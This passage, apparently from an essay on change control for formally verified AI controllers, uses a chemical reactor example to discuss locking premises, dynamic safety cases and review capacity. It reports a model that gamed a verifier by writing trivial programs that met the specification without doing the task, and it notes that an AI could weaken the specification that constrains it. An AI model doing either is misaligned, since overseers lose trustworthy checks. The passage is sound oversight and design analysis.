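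Someone who does not need the proof to succeed should approve the change. For the reactor, the approver should be an engineer who understands the reaction, because a specialist in formal logic might approve 182 °C as readily as Nypro's managers approved the bypass. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate cases in which two specifications differ. For example, the old specification forbids a run that peaks at 181 °C, and the new one allows it. The engineer could look at a simulation of that run and decide whether it is acceptable, without reading any formulas.

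A temporary relaxation of a limit has an expiry date, which the lock enforces. The site also has to keep the old controller and its proof, because a controller verified for 182 °C may not satisfy the original limit once that limit is restored.

The site keeps the original premises and, at every revision, runs the verifier on the current controller against both the current premises and the original ones. The run against the original premises may fail once someone has loosened a premise. Reviewers can see from the failures what the system can now do that the original premises would have ruled out. The site also limits the cumulative total of these departures.

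A simulation of medical AI in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) gives some support for this step. Each new model submitted for approval lost twice as much on one measure of accuracy as it gained on another. A policy that compared each model only with the last approved one consistently let quality decline. Policies that required each model to be acceptable against all previously approved ones controlled the decline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that some statistical safeguards against such a decline work only if the data come from the same conditions throughout. Somebody therefore also needs to check whether the world has changed since a fixed baseline was set.

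Finally, a team periodically redoes the hazard analysis, starting from the physical reactor rather than the existing specification. The team asks what could hurt someone, then checks whether the premises cover it.

| Step | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the premises | A prototype for smart contracts | A lock for specifications that can themselves change |
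| Recorded reasons | A control-system maker's form | Recording the logical type of each revision |
| Tracing affected claims | Algorithms and early tools, with most work still done by hand | Tracing from a world model's assumptions |
| Independent approval | Common practice at chemical plants | AI-generated cases for the approver |
| Expiry | Time limits on temporary changes at plants | Automatic return to the earlier premises and controller |
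| Fixed baseline and cumulative limit | A simulation with medical AI | Verification against the original premises, and a limit on their total revision |
| Fresh hazard analysis | Redone HAZOPs | The same exercise for formal premises |

### Safety cases that change with the system

If hazard analysis is repeated only every few years, the world model may become wrong in between, even if nobody revises it. Dynamic safety cases, which are designed to be updated from operating experience, are meant to fill these gaps. Denney and colleagues introduced the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. A traditional safety case establishes enough confidence to approve a design. According to *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), if operating experience forces people to rewrite the argument in a traditional case, that argument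 was invalid to begin with.

Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. They proposed a system that links each claim to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and partly automates the revision of the argument, according to the review *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They demonstrated it on a template for cyber risks. A successor, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), uses evidence from operation to raise or lower the numerical confidence in a claim.

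For the reactor, one claim would be that predictions are never wrong by more than 5 °C. The indicator would count the runs in which the measured peak exceeded the prediction by more than that, and a single such run would reopen the claim. Suppose the reactor completes 100 runs a month. If 1 percent of runs have errors that large, the chance of seeing none is 37 percent in the first month but only about 0.2 percent over six months. If one run in 10,000 has such an error, the chance of seeing none in six months is 94 percent. The indicator would therefore soon expose a careless cut in the uncertainty, but it would probably miss a rare error.

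The threshold for reopening a claim is also a premise, so it needs the same protection as the other premises. Otherwise, operators who tire of alerts may raise it a little at a time.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, come closest to combining this with formal verification. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. After a change, their framework would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and plan new evidence according to cost and importance. So far they have built only the design stage, in which a tool rewrites part of the safety argument whenever the formal specification or verification results change.

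That tool is useful because it keeps the document consistent with the specification. But if someone relaxed a property and the verifier confirmed the relaxed version, the tool would produce an equally tidy argument for it. The safety argument should therefore show the original and previous versions of the property next to the new one.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also report an earlier survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that maintaining safety cases was mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that analyses of a change's impact tended to mark more of the argument as affected than really was. If a tool reopened half the safety case for every revision, people would soon start ignoring its warnings.

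### Objections to the procedure

Change review covers changes to what the specification contains, but the worst danger may be something it has never contained. Mobil's staff tested their gasoline faithfully, but not for the chemical that contaminated it. AI makes such omissions more dangerous because it can find them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for writing code that passed a verifier. The model learned to write very short programs that satisfied the formal specification without doing the intended task. Some of them just called an existing function that already gave the answer. A fresh hazard analysis can catch such omissions, but only if someone on the team thinks of them.

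Even complete premises would not guarantee that a system acts safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead an AI agent to complete its task safely. This is only one experiment, but two later benchmarks show a similar pattern. It suggests that reviewers should examine whole runs, not only the individual rules that a revision affects.

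AI will probably write many of the revisions, but it isn't yet good at this. The same survey finds that when AI translates ordinary language into formal language, the result usually has correct syntax but often the wrong meaning, so a proof based on it may give false assurance. *SWE-Proof* (2026) turned 500 real programming tasks into problems with machine-checked proofs and found that writing the specification was the main unsolved difficulty. Verification tools offer little help with this. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) explains that they show that a program meets its specification but can barely assess whether the specification captures what people wanted.

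At a minimum, an AI system should not be able to approve revisions to the specification that constrains it. For a system trained to pass the verifier, weakening the specification would be the easiest way to pass. A separate AI could criticise each revision, but two models trained on similar data may overlook the same problems. Some of the cases shown to human approvers should therefore come from random sampling or a mechanical search, so that the AI that wrote the revision doesn't choose all the evidence for it.

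Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up with the changes. Ammann estimates that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. The framework reduces what people must review because it separates the AI system from its premises, the specification and world model. Developers could retrain a controller every hour and let the verifier check it against the same specification. Only revisions to the specification or world model would have to wait for human review.

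Suppose developers propose 200 revisions a week and each takes three hours to review. That is 600 hours of work, enough for 15 full-time reviewers. If the verifier proves that 180 of the revisions are equivalent to what they replace, the other 20 take 60 hours, which two people could manage. That proportion is invented, and a real team might find few equivalent revisions. The backlog would then grow, but unlike a refinery with a broken pump, the system could usually continue under its old premises while revisions awaited review.

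Waiting for review is unsafe if the old world model turns out to be wrong. A site that learns its cooling water can reach 35 °C should switch to the wider model at once, and use the backup if the proof fails. Emergency revisions like this could take effect before review, but revisions that relax a limit or remove possibilities from the model should always be reviewed first.

Reviewing every update to a world model that learns continuously would be impractical. Reviewers could instead approve a range for each quantity the model learns, and the verifier would check the controller against the whole range. Updates within the approved ranges would need no further review, much as the FDA lets manufacturers make changes it has authorised in advance. Wider ranges make the proof harder, so developers would have to accept either a more cautious controller or narrower ranges with more frequent reviews.

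The lack of a common unit is harder to overcome. The reactor's margin could be totalled because both kinds of revision used degrees. Other revisions may share no unit, such as one that removes pump failures from the world model and one that lets the controller override an alarm. Where the verifier can bound the probability of harm, it could calculate that bound under both the original and the current premises, as nuclear plants do with core damage. Where it cannot, the run against the original premises gives a list of differences but no total. A site could limit how many differences stay open for each hazard, but that is as crude as limiting the number of overrides at a plant.

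A looser premise is sometimes right. The designers may have chosen an uncertainty of 10 °C because they had little data, and a rule that fixed this figure permanently would keep it in place even after better data became available. An overcautious controller also wastes energy or product, and operators may start to bypass it. The procedure should therefore let evidence change the baseline, but under stricter conditions than those for an ordinary revision.

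The evidence has to be new and come from the conditions in which the system will run. If 300 independent runs contain no error above 5 °C, engineers can be 95 percent confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 percent of runs. They would need about 30,000 runs without such an error to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. Runs that peak at 180 °C provide little evidence about accuracy at 190 °C, so the site would have to raise the temperature in stages and collect data at each.

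The site should also approve the smaller uncertainty separately from any plan to use it. In the example, reviewers would first decide whether 5 °C was justified, and only then decide how much of the recalculated margin to give up for a hotter reactor.
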